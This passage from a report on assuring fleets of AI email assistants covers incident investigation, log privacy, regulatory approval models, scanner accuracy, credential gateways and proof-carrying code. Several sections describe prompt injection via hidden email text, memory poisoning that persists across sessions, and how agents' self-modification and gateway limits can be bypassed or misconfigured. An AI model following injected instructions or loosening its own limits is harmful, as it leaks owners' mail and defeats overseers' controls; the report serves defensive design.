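Random variation also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Galeone and colleagues had an automatic system rewrite the finance agent's instructions to correct the mistakes it found. The first rewrite met seven more criteria than the version before it, but two of the seven identical runs differed by the same amount. A further rewrite scored 14 percentage points higher than the original on the questions used to design it. On nine new questions, the gain was 1.5 points, well within the normal variation. A developer who corrects a skill after an incident should test it repeatedly, and on emails other than the one involved in the incident.

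### Finding everyone who is exposed

Developers can look for other exposed deployments by comparing file hashes, by checking which skill or generator version produced the code, or by running a behavioural test on every deployment. The Lovable sites show how much the results can differ:

| Method | What it would have found among the 1,645 sites | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the same file hash | Probably only the site already known to be faulty | Misses the same fault in different code |
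| Search by generator and date | Every site that Lovable generated in the affected period | Can't distinguish faulty sites from sound ones |
| Send each site a test request | The 170 sites that Palmer's script found | Misses faults that the test doesn't trigger |

A hash search gives few false alarms, and the same repair works for every match. But when every copy is different, the search may find nothing, and the developers might wrongly conclude that nobody else is at risk.

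A search by generator can be too broad. If the developers had warned the owners of all 1,645 sites, about nine in ten of those sites would have had no fault that the script could find. People who receive many such warnings may stop reading them. The search can also be too narrow, because different generators make the same mistakes. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* lists disabled row-level security among the flaws common to every major service of this kind, and reports that its competitor Bolt.new left the feature off by default.

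The behavioural test worked best here because it checked for the harm itself, whatever the code looked like. By Palmer's account, Lovable's own scan checked whether a rule existed, so a site with a useless rule would have passed. But Palmer's test couldn't find data that was exposed only to logged-in visitors.

The websites were also easy to test because they were public. In another search, the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable and three other companies. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Nobody can scan 1,000 personal assistants this way, because they run on their owners' computers. The developers would have to send each owner a test, and some owners would never run it.

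The test must also be harmless. Palmer's script had to request real people's data to check whether a database was open. A test for email assistants should use an invented mailbox and contacts, with a stand-in for the email provider so that no message leaves the computer.

The methods work best together. Developers can use generator records to decide whom to contact first, a behavioural test to find out which of those owners' copies have the fault, and hashes to identify owners who can use the same repair. Owners with no generator record should get the test too, and it should come in several variations, as in the sampling example.

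### An invoice that went to the wrong person

Suppose the owner of assistant 412 asks it to forward an invoice to Dana Reed, an accountant. The invoice goes to Dana Reid, a former client. The investigator collects the following evidence:

1. The text that the connector gave the model, including the contact list.
2. The tool call that the model wrote, with the recipient's address.
3. The request that the connector sent to the email provider.
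4. The provider's own record of the message.

The investigator then looks for the first of these in which something is wrong. This shows which component failed, and further tests show how many other owners are at risk:

| What the evidence shows | Where the cause lies | Whom to warn |
|---|---|---|
| The model received the right contact details but wrote Reid's address, and sometimes does so again in replays | The model that runs the assistant | Everyone whose assistant uses that model version and can send mail |
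| The model wrote Reed's address but the connector sent the invoice to Reid, and many newly generated connectors do the same | The generator's instructions, if changing them removes the fault | Everyone whose connector came from that version of the skill |
| The model wrote Reed's address but the connector sent the invoice to Reid, and newly generated connectors don't do this | Connector 412 alone | The owner of assistant 412 and anyone with the same code |

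To test the model, the investigator can replay the step 200 times with the recorded text, and another 200 times with Reid replaced in the contacts by someone with a quite different name. If the model picks the wrong person six times in the first set and never in the second, the similar names probably caused the mistakes. A different connector wouldn't have prevented the original mistake, so the warning should go to owners, whatever code they run, and to the provider.

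If the model's tool call was correct, the investigator reads the connector's code. The code might ignore the address, search the contacts for "Dana" and take the first result. To find out why the coding agent wrote it that way, the investigator has the same agent write 50 new connectors from the recorded request and tests each with the same two contacts.

Suppose 20 of the 50 connectors have the fault, and the skill contains the sentence "let the owner refer to people by first name". The investigator removes that sentence and generates another 50. If none of the new connectors has the fault, the sentence caused it, and the developers should correct the skill. If about 20 still have it, the coding agent's model tends to write connectors this way even without the sentence. The warning should go to everyone whose connector that model wrote, even if they used another skill. That model may not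 be the one that runs their assistants.

If none of the first 50 makes the mistake, the cause is probably specific to connector 412. The owner may have edited the code, or the coding agent may have copied a bad example from a web page. But even with 50 clean results, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 6%, or about 60 of the 1,000 connectors. The developers now have a test that takes only one email, so they should still offer it to every owner.

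The contact list in the first piece of evidence is easy to overlook. Suppose connector 412 had merged the two Danas into one entry with Reid's address before passing the list to the model. The model would then have written the wrong address, and anyone who saw only the tool call would have blamed the model for the connector's mistake.

Investigators may be inclined to blame the model even when they have more evidence. Galeone and colleagues classified 20 of the finance agent's failures by who would have to fix them. Thirteen needed better instructions, three needed changes to the tools, and four needed a different model. Four language models then read the same records without seeing this classification. They agreed with the original analysis about what had gone wrong in 75 of 80 judgments, but blamed the agent's model in 66 of the 80. They were identifying what had made the error rather than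 who would have to fix it. The latter is more useful for deciding whom to warn.

The cause of a failure can also differ between runs of the same task. One finance question failed twice because of the tools and once because of the instructions, though part of this variation came from the program that classified the failures. The investigator of the misdirected invoice should therefore keep looking after finding one fault, particularly if that fault doesn't explain every wrong delivery.

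### The privacy cost

The evidence in this example includes an invoice, a contact list and the owner's instructions. Keeping such records for every action would duplicate much of the owner's mail. Most of the people who wrote that mail have never heard of the assistant, and a thief would learn as much from the log as from the mailbox.

Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after a day but keeps full transcripts of conversations, which is bad for both investigation and privacy. When an owner deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index, so the owner may believe that private messages are gone when they are still on the disk.

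Ezell and colleagues recommend putting only redacted logs in incident reports, while developers keep the complete logs for investigators who ask for them. Developers would store the complete logs for a limited time by default, and longer if an investigation needed them. They could also keep logs longer where an agent handles money or other high-risk tasks. Some AI companies offer approved customers an agreement to store nothing, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible.

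To warn the right owners, a fleet's developers need each connector's hash, the versions of the skill and the models, the permissions, and a way to contact the owner. They don't need anyone's mail, so the messages and detailed logs can stay encrypted on the owner's computer until the owner agrees to release the relevant part. The connector's source code should probably stay there too, because it may contain personal details.

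To make the address logs less revealing, the connector could replace each address with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that depends on a secret key. The key is needed because anyone with a list of likely addresses could run them all through an ordinary hash function and look for matches. With keyed hashes, an investigator could see that the address changed between the model's tool call and the request to the provider, without learning either address. But they couldn't see that the names Reed and Reid are similar, or replay the model's choice, so they would still need the owner's permission to read the original text.

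When logs are kept for a limited time, they may be deleted before anyone notices a mistake. Dana Reed might not ask about a missing invoice for two months, and in 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default. Owners can reduce this problem by keeping the old connector code and version records for a year or more, since these take up little space and reveal much less than the mail. An investigator could then still find a fault in the connector by running the old code with invented contacts. But if the model chose the wrong address, the text it had read would be gone, and the investigator could only guess why it made that choice.

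## Approving a process or a range: aircraft tools, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Incident analysis starts after something has gone wrong, but regulators have to decide beforehand whether people may use a product. They usually approve one design and require every copy to match it, as the FAA does with aircraft. The 1,000 connectors have no common design to match. But regulators also approve some products that differ from one another or change after sale. They do this by approving either the process that makes the product or a range of variations in advance.

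### Qualify the generator or check its output

Aircraft manufacturers often use code generators. An engineer draws a diagram of how a function should behave, and the generator translates it into source code. One industry standard, DO-178C, covers aircraft software, and another, DO-330, covers the tools that help to produce it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises both as an acceptable way to meet the regulations, though not the only one.

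A manufacturer can either verify the generated code independently, in which case the generator needs no approval, or qualify the generator, which means collecting enough evidence about the tool to justify skipping some of those checks. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards, reports in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) that aircraft projects typically don't qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program anyway.

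DO-330 has five levels of tool qualification. A code generator has to meet 76 objectives if it writes the most critical software and nobody checks its code against the diagrams. Most tools are checkers, which can miss an error but can't put one into the aircraft. They have to meet only 14 objectives, and their users don't need to know how the developers built them.

*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains what a manufacturer gains by qualifying a code generator. The tool's developers write down every rule for turning a diagram into code, verify the rules and test whether the generator follows them. This takes about as much effort as developing the aircraft software. Engineers can then skip some checks on each new program, because the evidence about the translation carries over. They still need new evidence that each diagram is correct, since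 a qualified generator will turn a wrong diagram into wrong code.

The qualification covers one version of the tool for use on a specific aircraft system. Another project can reuse the evidence if it has the same version, working environment and requirements for the tool, and needs no higher level of qualification. When the tool or its environment changes, somebody has to analyse the effects and repeat the affected tests.

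DO-178C also has a category called user-modifiable software. An airline can change this software within limits set in advance, without a new review by the regulator, provided that the changes can't interfere with the rest of the aircraft's software. The airline is then responsible for verifying its changes. This is probably the closest aviation comes to NanoClaw.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

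An FAA order (2003) allowed only deterministic tools to qualify, but the FAA warned against reading this too strictly. A tool's output could vary if somebody showed that every possible variation was correct. But tools that affected the final executable had to give exactly the same output each time. The FAA has since deleted this chapter of the order, but the distinction between the two kinds of tool is still useful.

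Under the looser standard, a coding agent could write 1,000 different connectors and still qualify, as long as someone could show that every connector it might write was correct. Nobody can show this at present, because the agent has no list of translation rules to review and an owner's request for "an email connector" doesn't define a correct one. Making the model deterministic would help with the stricter standard, but it wouldn't help show that the connectors are correct.

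*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a related difficulty with DO-178C, which requires developers to link each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Nobody can link a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. This is a good objection to qualifying the coding agent, but an assessor can still link requirements to the connector, because it is ordinary source code.

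For now, regulators and engineers mostly favour checking an AI tool's output. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, holds that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on unverified output for safety. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, recommends keeping a human involved until the qualification standard changes. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion* (2026) lists two standards in preparation: a draft ISO standard with an appendix on qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026.

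Some developers already seem to work this way. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a pilot at the automotive supplier Aumovio in which developers used an AI assistant's verification tool more than any of its other tools, and ran it on their own existing code as well as on generated code.

But human review doesn't scale well. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and found that human review was still the trusted check but was becoming a bottleneck. One company in a safety-regulated field required two people to review code. If two reviewers each spent half a day on every connector, reviewing the fleet would take 1,000 working days, and they would have to start again whenever the coding agent rewrote something.

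### Giving the generator security requirements

Even if nobody can qualify a coding agent, its developers can try to make it write code with fewer flaws. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) tests whether it helps to tell the agent which security requirements apply. A server matched words in the task to a catalogue of requirements and returned the relevant ones, without any code or solutions. Farinha used two sets of tasks. In DualGauge, the agent writes short Python programs, and a language model judges the test results. In BaxBench, the agent writes server applications, which are tested with real exploits.

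| | Without the requirements | With the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: programs that passed every security test | 26 of 59 | 46 of 59 |
| DualGauge: programs that passed every functional test | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 |
| DualGauge: programs that passed both | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 |
| BaxBench, one model call per task: applications that worked | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| BaxBench, one model call per task: applications that worked and resisted every attack | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

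The security gain on DualGauge is large and unlikely to be due to chance. On BaxBench, the share of working applications that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%, about the same as the 85% the model achieved when the prompt named the weaknesses being tested. So the model could often write secure code but did not identify which protections the task needed. An owner who asks for an email connector is unlikely to mention hidden text, but a list of requirements could include it.

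However, fewer of the programs worked, and neither benchmark showed a significant increase in programs that were both working and secure. Six BaxBench applications failed functional tests that the versions without requirements had passed. Farinha attributes four of the failures to stricter code. For example, one application would not start with the 11-character secret key the benchmark supplied. Rejecting the key may be the right behaviour, but an owner whose connector won't start could easily ask the coding agent to remove the check.

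Farinha ran each task only once per condition, so the results don't show how much the agent's work varies between runs, which is what matters most for a fleet. The catalogue was Farinha's own, and no outside experts had reviewed it. Even with the requirements, 13 of the 59 DualGauge programs failed at least one security test. Supplying requirements is well worth doing, but it is far from enough to justify skipping checks on the output.

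The catalogue does make those checks easier to organise, because each requirement has a permanent identifier and each release is numbered. A provenance record could name the release that the coding agent received for connector 412, and an assessor could check the code against that release. Farinha recommends measuring whether code meets the requirements that apply to it, since tests for known weaknesses find only the weaknesses their designers thought of.

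### What the scanners miss

Automatic checkers would be cheaper than human reviewers, but their record on agent skills is poor. OpenClaw's public marketplace, ClawHub, publishes results from three scanners. One uses a language model, one analyses the files without running them, and the third, VirusTotal, combines the verdicts of many security companies' products. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the three disagreed about 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills they had all scanned.

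To find out how often the scanners were right, two reviewers with software security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved disagreements through discussion. They concluded that 69 needed a warning. A scanner's sensitivity is the share of skills needing a warning that it flags. After weighting the sample to represent the 276 skills it came from, Xiong and Zhang found sensitivities ranging from 21.67% to 61.06%.

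If 100 of the 1,000 connectors had a serious flaw and the scanners performed as well on them as before, the best scanner would miss about 39 and the worst about 78. Even if the best one raised no false alarms, about 4% of the connectors it passed would be flawed, compared with 10% before the scan.

The rates for connectors could be quite different. The researchers included only the 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to an archive, so the sample doesn't represent the whole marketplace. The reviewers also flagged anything that deserved human attention, not just malware. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify did much better, but on the more clear-cut task of finding malicious skills. Nobody should assume that a scanner is accurate until somebody has compared its results with careful human judgments.

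A checker with a narrow job may be more reliable. According to Pothon, aircraft developers can use a qualified checker on the output of an unqualified generator, but they have to consider whether it covers everything that matters and whether a single error could affect both tools. The risk of a shared error makes a language model a bad choice for checking connectors written by the same model, since Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from one model tend to fail together. An ordinary program that compares a connector's permissions with a fixed list would be more independent, although it would check only the permissions.

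### Implants made for one patient

Medical regulators have long dealt with products made for one person. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators work on common rules, distinguishes custom-made devices from patient-matched ones in *Definitions for Personalized Medical Devices* (2018). For a custom-made device, a health professional specifies an individual design in writing because nothing on the market meets the patient's needs. A patient-matched device, such as a jaw implant that a manufacturer shapes from a scan, must stay within a "specified design envelope". The envelope sets minimum and maximum dimensions, limits on mechanical performance and other relevant properties.

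The regulator can assess the envelope and the manufacturing process once, and a new implant within them needs no separate assessment. Typically the manufacturer tests the worst cases, such as the thinnest plate under the heaviest load, and applies the results to the designs in between. The approval doesn't cover designs outside the envelope. The manufacturer is responsible for every implant, even if a surgeon helped design it.

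Testing the extremes works because a plate's strength changes gradually with its thickness. In code, changing a single word can turn a request for read-only access to a mailbox into a request for full control, so testing the shortest and longest connectors would reveal almost nothing about those of medium length.

The medical device production system, which IMDRF's later guidance on regulatory pathways covers, is even more like a coding agent. A company supplies a hospital with the equipment and materials to make a particular type of device for the hospital's own patients. The company is responsible for showing that the system makes safe devices when the hospital follows the instructions. The supplier of a coding agent could make a similar promise about email connectors, but it would have to restrict what owners could ask for, because a general coding agent will try to build almost anything,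 whereas a production system makes one type of device from specified materials.

### Changes agreed in advance

Other medical products change after approval. Under section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It asks for three parts:

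1. A description of the modifications. This includes whether the manufacturer will make each change by hand or automatically, and whether all devices will change in the same way or differ between hospitals or patients.
2. A modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test each change against stated criteria and deliver the update.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes might affect one another.

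The FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and expects the device to keep its intended use. The manufacturer repeats the agreed tests on the changed device, since old results don't carry over, and can release the update without the FDA first reviewing the new results. A change outside the plan, or one that fails the agreed tests, generally needs a new application.

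Many US devices reach the market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device had a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA reviewed, not one changed under the plan. This prevents a series of small changes from moving the standard.

The manufacturer has to carry out the plan itself, so a hospital that had a coding agent rewrite its device's software wouldn't be covered. Under FDA rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use can count as a remanufacturer, with their own legal duties.

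### The EU AI Act and the person who changes the system

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The assessment remains valid until someone makes a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 then requires a new assessment, even if the same user keeps using the changed system.

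Article 43 also covers systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to them don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's approach, but the Act has far less detail about what the description must contain.

Under Article 25, a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. So does a business that repurposes an ordinary AI system in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, though it normally has to give the new provider information and technical access.

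Most of the 1,000 email assistants wouldn't be high-risk. But suppose the owner of assistant 412 runs a small company and asks the coding agent to rank job applications as they arrive. The coding agent isn't a legal person and can't take on a provider's duties, so the company would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without anyone there having read the code.

Several points are unsettled:

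- It isn't clear whether an assistant "continues to learn" when a coding agent rewrites its connector but the underlying model stays the same.
- The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must plan a change. "The owner may add read-only folders" would probably be precise enough, and "the owner may add any integration" probably wouldn't.
- If a provider designed the assistant to rewrite itself, an owner could argue that the provider had foreseen the change and should still be responsible.
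- The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but Article 25 also applies to any "other third-party", which might include them.

The Act instructs the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which may answer some of these questions. The Commission has time to do so because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Most systems already in use by those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so an assistant that a coding agent keeps rewriting could lose the exemption quickly.

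### What agent certificates do about changes

Proposals for certifying agents tend to be stricter about changes. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe a Trust Certificate that applies to one exact combination of code hash, model version and the formal description of an industry's rules used to produce the tests. Changing any of these voids the certificate, and it is not transferable to another agent. Agents that pass at least 95% of their tests are approved, and a human decides on those that pass between 80% and 95%.

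The email fleet would need 1,000 of these certificates, and correcting a spelling mistake in connector 412 would void one of them. Tuan and Sanyal also want the tests to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but in their pilot the best method of generating tests covered only 48.3%.

AIUC-1, the certification scheme with quarterly retests, leaves more decisions to the company. Its 2025 version required companies to document which changes to an AI system needed formal review, and to test the system before making those changes. A company could therefore decide whether a rewritten connector needed review. This is reasonable if the company makes all the changes, but less so if each customer's coding agent makes them. A connector rewritten the day after a retest could run for almost three months before the next retest, which might examine a different copy.

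NIST, the US standards agency, started an Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Tuan and Sanyal list its subjects as identity, security and interoperability. Standards on those subjects could help identify a changed agent, but they wouldn't necessarily specify when it needs a new assessment.

### Repeating the tests for every deployment

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) proposes reusing the test procedure, but not the scores, from one deployment to the next. The tester keeps the agents and their task the same, changes one rule and measures the effect. Chen demonstrated this with a simple game in which three agents decide how much of their own resources to contribute to a shared target. If they fall short, a rule determines which agent, if any, is eliminated. Chen ran 33,924 games with five rules and seven models.

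The scores depended heavily on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest of the five rules for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9% of its agents on average, but the least safe for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58%. A single sentence in the prompt could also make a large difference. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent's elimination rate rose from 22% to 81% when the prompt identified who would be eliminated, although the rule was the same.

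Chen therefore recommends repeating the procedure for each deployment, using its own model and circumstances, and again whenever the model, prompt, rule or resources change. A game about elimination is very different from email, and Chen varied models and rules but not generated code. The effect of one sentence is still a good reason for caution, because the 1,000 owners' standing instructions differ by far more than one sentence.

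Chen gives no dollar cost, but other figures allow a rough estimate. Sending an assistant 50 attack emails three times each takes 150 runs. In one of Farinha's experiments, an agent wrote solutions to 28 tasks under three conditions for about $15, or 18 cents a solution. If a test run costs the same, testing one assistant costs about $27 and testing the whole fleet about $27,000. If 5% of the assistants change each week, retesting them adds about $1,300 a week.

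A company could afford this, though a volunteer project might not. The estimate leaves out the human work, which could easily cost more. Somebody has to build a realistic test mailbox for each assistant, investigate the failures and persuade owners to take part. Even if an assistant passed all 150 runs, its failure rate on such emails could be as high as 2%.

### An approved range for email connectors

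Each of these approaches would handle a new connector in the fleet differently:

| Approach | What the assessor would approve | When the approval would cover a new connector | What would end the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified generator | One version of the coding agent, with its model and instructions | Whenever that agent wrote it for the approved purpose | A change to the agent that the evidence doesn't cover |
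| Design range | A list of permitted properties and a process for making connectors | If it has the permitted properties | A property outside the range |
| Change control plan | A list of planned changes, with tests and pass marks | If the change is on the list and the connector passes | An unplanned change or a failed test |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | The system and the changes described in its documentation | If the provider planned for it in the assessment | A substantial modification |

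Since nobody can yet qualify the coding agent, the most practical choice for the fleet is to combine a design range with a change control plan. The range for a basic email connector might require that its credential can read mail but not send or delete it, that it connects only to the email provider, that it uses only listed packages at exact versions, and that it never gives the model text that a human reader of the email wouldn't see.

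Suppose 800 of the 1,000 connectors only need to read mail. An assessor could examine the range and its tests once, and the developers could then check each connector against them. The provider's records show what a credential permits, and a simple program can compare the packages with the list. Handling of hidden text needs an automatic behavioural test, such as 50 emails that hide text in different ways. The other 200 connectors, which also send mail, would need a second range with rules about recipients.

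If the owner of connector 412 later wants it to send replies, the new version falls outside the first range. The developers' plan could allow it into the second range once it passes the extra tests. If the owner skips those tests, the approval no longer applies, although the assistant will probably keep working as before. The developers should therefore state from the start that they take responsibility only for connectors that are inside a range and have passed its tests, and that owners are responsible for the rest.

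Unlike an implant manufacturer, the developers must check each new member of the range, so the approval is only as reliable as that check. If one condition were "contains no code that could leak mail" and the developers relied on a scanner with 61% sensitivity, they would approve about four in ten of the connectors that violated it. The range should therefore use conditions that somebody can measure directly, such as what the credential permits.

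## Containers, credential gateways and proofs: limits outside the generated code

An enforced limit restricts what a connector does, whatever its code, while checking the connector against an approved range shows only what its code was like on the day of the check. If the email provider issues a credential that can only read mail, a connector can't use it to send mail, however badly the coding agent wrote the program. A gateway, which is a program between the assistant and outside services, can impose finer limits, such as a list of approved recipients.

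For the 1,000 email assistants, the argument has four premises:

1. Every email that an assistant sends passes through a gateway.
2. Neither the assistant nor its generated code can change the gateway or its rules.
3. The gateway refuses every message to an address that the owner hasn't approved.
4. All 1,000 assistants have this gateway, with this rule switched on.

If all four premises are true, no assistant in the fleet can email an unapproved address. None of the premises is about the connector's code, so the conclusion covers connector 412 and connectors not yet written. It also doesn't depend on the model happening to write safe code, because the gateway applies the same rule whatever the model writes.

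Security engineers call a component like this a reference monitor. They want it to be small because the whole argument depends on someone having checked it thoroughly.

### What passes through NanoClaw's gateway

NanoClaw's developers assume that prompt injection will eventually succeed, so they design for an agent that follows the attacker's instructions. Each session runs in its own container under an unprivileged user account. The container holds the session's files, the agent's workspace and some shared program code, but not the owner's home directory or login keys.

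It doesn't hold the email credential either. NanoClaw's documentation from October 2026 describes how an agent can use Gmail without one:

1. The email tool starts up with a placeholder where the credential should be.
2. It sends its request to Gmail through the gateway, which by default is a product called OneCLI Agent Vault.
3. The gateway looks up the stored credential for that service. If the owner has required approval, it holds the request until an administrator decides.
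4. The gateway swaps the placeholder for the real credential and forwards the request.

The agent can therefore use the mailbox but can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere. If the gateway is unreachable, NanoClaw doesn't start the container.

The first premise is weaker than this suggests, because containers also have ordinary internet access by default. An owner can switch on NanoClaw's egress lockdown, which puts the containers on an internal network where they can reach only the gateway. The developers leave it off by default because it breaks any tool that needs direct internet access. Without the lockdown, an assistant still needs the gateway to use the owner's Gmail credential, but the gateway can't check traffic that doesn't pass through it. The default installation therefore supports the claim that assistants use the mailbox only through the gateway, but not the broader claim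 that the owner's mail can't leave by any other route.

NanoClaw delivers an agent's chat messages through its host process, which runs outside the containers and keeps the tokens for channels such as Telegram. A recipient rule in the credential gateway therefore has no effect on these messages. The host process has its own list of destinations for each agent, which an assessor would also have to examine.

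A generated connector is subject to all these limits only if it runs inside the container. But an owner can have a coding agent add a messaging channel or change the router, and that code runs in the host process, which the developers treat as trusted. The argument above doesn't cover a badly written connector there, so the fleet's developers would have to require generated email connectors to run inside the container.

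### What an agent can change about itself

The second premise requires that the agent can't loosen its own limits. NanoClaw divides an agent's surroundings as follows:

| Part of the assistant | Can the agent change it? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Program source and container configuration | No | The container can only read these files |
| Tool servers | With an administrator's approval | NanoClaw adds the server and restarts the container |
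| Packages for all future sessions | With an administrator's approval | NanoClaw rebuilds the container's software and restarts it |
| Packages for one session | Yes | The package isn't available in other sessions |
| Memory, standing instructions and workspace files | Yes | The change takes effect without any approval |

When the agent asks for a persistent package or a tool server, an administrator gets a card with the names and the agent's stated reason. If NanoClaw can't find an administrator to ask, the request fails. The list of extra folders that a container may open is in a file that no container can reach. For code inside the container, these sensible arrangements support the second premise well.

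An agent can't specify a version when it requests a package, although NanoClaw's own skills can. Two owners who approve the same package a month apart may therefore still end up with assistants that have different code.

The last row of the table shows the largest security gap. An attacker who gets one instruction into an agent's memory can influence every later session in the same workspace. NanoClaw keeps no approval trail for memory edits, and the folder that contains them isn't under version control, so an owner who wants to know when an odd instruction appeared needs their own backups. A daily copy stored outside the container would cost little and help an investigator a lot.

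A corrupted memory can't change the gateway's rules. If the memory contains an instruction to copy every message to a stranger, a gateway that allows only approved recipients still blocks the copies. This is the main attraction of enforced limits for agents that change themselves.

### Writing the rules correctly

According to OneCLI, a gateway rule that blocks Gmail deletions blocks them every time, whatever the agent was told or tricked into doing. That fairly describes how the software applies rules, but someone still has to write them, and the gateway will apply a mistaken rule just as consistently.

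OneCLI's organisation rules can block an operation, require approval for it or limit how often an agent may perform it. The gateway reads the rules from the top and obeys the first one that matches. Suppose an administrator writes two:

- Allow everything in Gmail.
- Allow sending in Gmail, but only with approval.

In this order the second rule never runs, because the first matches every send request. If the order is reversed, sending needs approval and every other request is allowed. Edits stay in a draft until somebody publishes them, so an assessor should read the published rules rather than the ones on an administrator's screen.

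A recipient list is harder to express. OneCLI's conditions test whether a request contains a given piece of text, but the rule in premise 3 requires the gateway to read every recipient field of the message and confirm that every address is on the owner's list. A fleet's developers would probably have to write and test that check themselves.

### The same limits on 1,000 computers

Under the fourth premise, the gateway and its rules have to be in place everywhere. In the public OpenClaw configurations, no backup or active deployment used the sandbox, which suggests that owners may not turn on protections that are left to them.

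Two NanoClaw owners can both have a credential gateway and still have different limits. One may use OneCLI and the other its alternative, Iron Proxy, and only one may have turned on egress lockdown. Organisation-wide rules exist only in OneCLI's cloud and enterprise editions, which a company could use to give all its employees' assistants the same rules. In the free community edition, an owner can allow, block or require approval for each tool for each agent, but nobody can publish a rule to everyone centrally, so a thousand separate volunteers would each have to choose the right settings.

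Even a correct setting may not be in force. Releasebot's *NanoCo Release Notes* (2026) lists a change, in a release candidate from 19 November, that extends egress lockdown to agents already running when the owner turned it on. Before this change, someone who read only the settings could have believed an agent was locked down when it wasn't.

If 95% of owners meet each of the four premises, and the premises are independent, only about 81% meet all four. The developers shouldn't rely on owners' answers to a questionnaire. They could have each installation report its gateway version, published rules and lockdown setting, then run a harmless test in which the assistant tries to email an unapproved address that the developers control. If the email is refused, the limit works on that computer for that route. If it arrives, the owner needs help. This is much easier than examining 1,000 connectors,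 because the same test works for all of them.

### Proofs that travel with the code

A gateway monitors a program while it runs, but a proof can establish beforehand that the program can't break a rule, as Necula showed in *Proof-Carrying Code* in 1997. The computer that will run the program, called the host, publishes a safety policy. Whoever supplies the program also supplies a formal proof that it obeys the policy. A small checker on the host works out from the code what must be true for the program to comply, then confirms that the proof establishes it. The host doesn't have to trust the supplier or rely on a signature or outside authority.

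Checking a proof is quick and mechanical, even though finding one can be hard. In early work with Peter Lee, Necula applied the method to packet filters, short programs that select network traffic inside the core of an operating system. Each filter needed only one check, which took one to three milliseconds, and then ran without further safety checks.

For email, the policy might be that the program passes an address to the send function only if that address is on the approved list. Three connectors could handle this differently:

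- Connector A looks for the address on the list and calls the send function only if it finds a match. The proof notes that the call is reachable only after a successful match.
- Connector B numbers the approved recipients and has the model choose a number. The code rejects numbers outside the list's range, so whatever entry it picks must be on the list.
- Connector C searches all the owner's contacts for "Dana" and sends to the first result. No valid proof exists, because a contact need not be an approved recipient.

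The checker accepts both A and B even though they share no logic, and the same guarantee holds for each. An assessor would need to examine only the policy and the checker. This suits the fleet well because it gives a reason to trust each connector without claiming that the connectors are alike.

A coding agent could write the proof along with the connector. The model wouldn't need to be trustworthy, because the checker would reject a wrong proof and the agent could try again. A weak model would therefore make the process slower and more expensive, but it wouldn't make the connectors unsafe. *Galápagos* already used a model and a separate checker in a similar way, but only for single functions.

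Whole agents are much harder to verify. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) cites a systematic survey of ways to specify, verify and enforce agent behaviour. No method in the survey combined soundness (never accepting something unsafe) with scalability, a correct account of what the user meant, and safety across a whole task.

Checking a proof about a connector requires an exact account of what every instruction and library call does, which is difficult because a connector in Python or JavaScript may depend on dozens of outside packages. Some policies are also hard to state formally. "Every recipient is on this list" is easy to write in logic, but "the model never receives text that a human reader wouldn't see" requires a definition of what a human reader sees. If that definition is wrong, the checker could accept a proof for a connector that still passes hidden text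 to the model.

It therefore seems sensible to prove only one small part of the connector at first, such as the function that sends mail, and to rely on the container and the gateway for the rest. The checker would have to run again whenever a coding agent rewrites the proved part.

### Certificates for single actions

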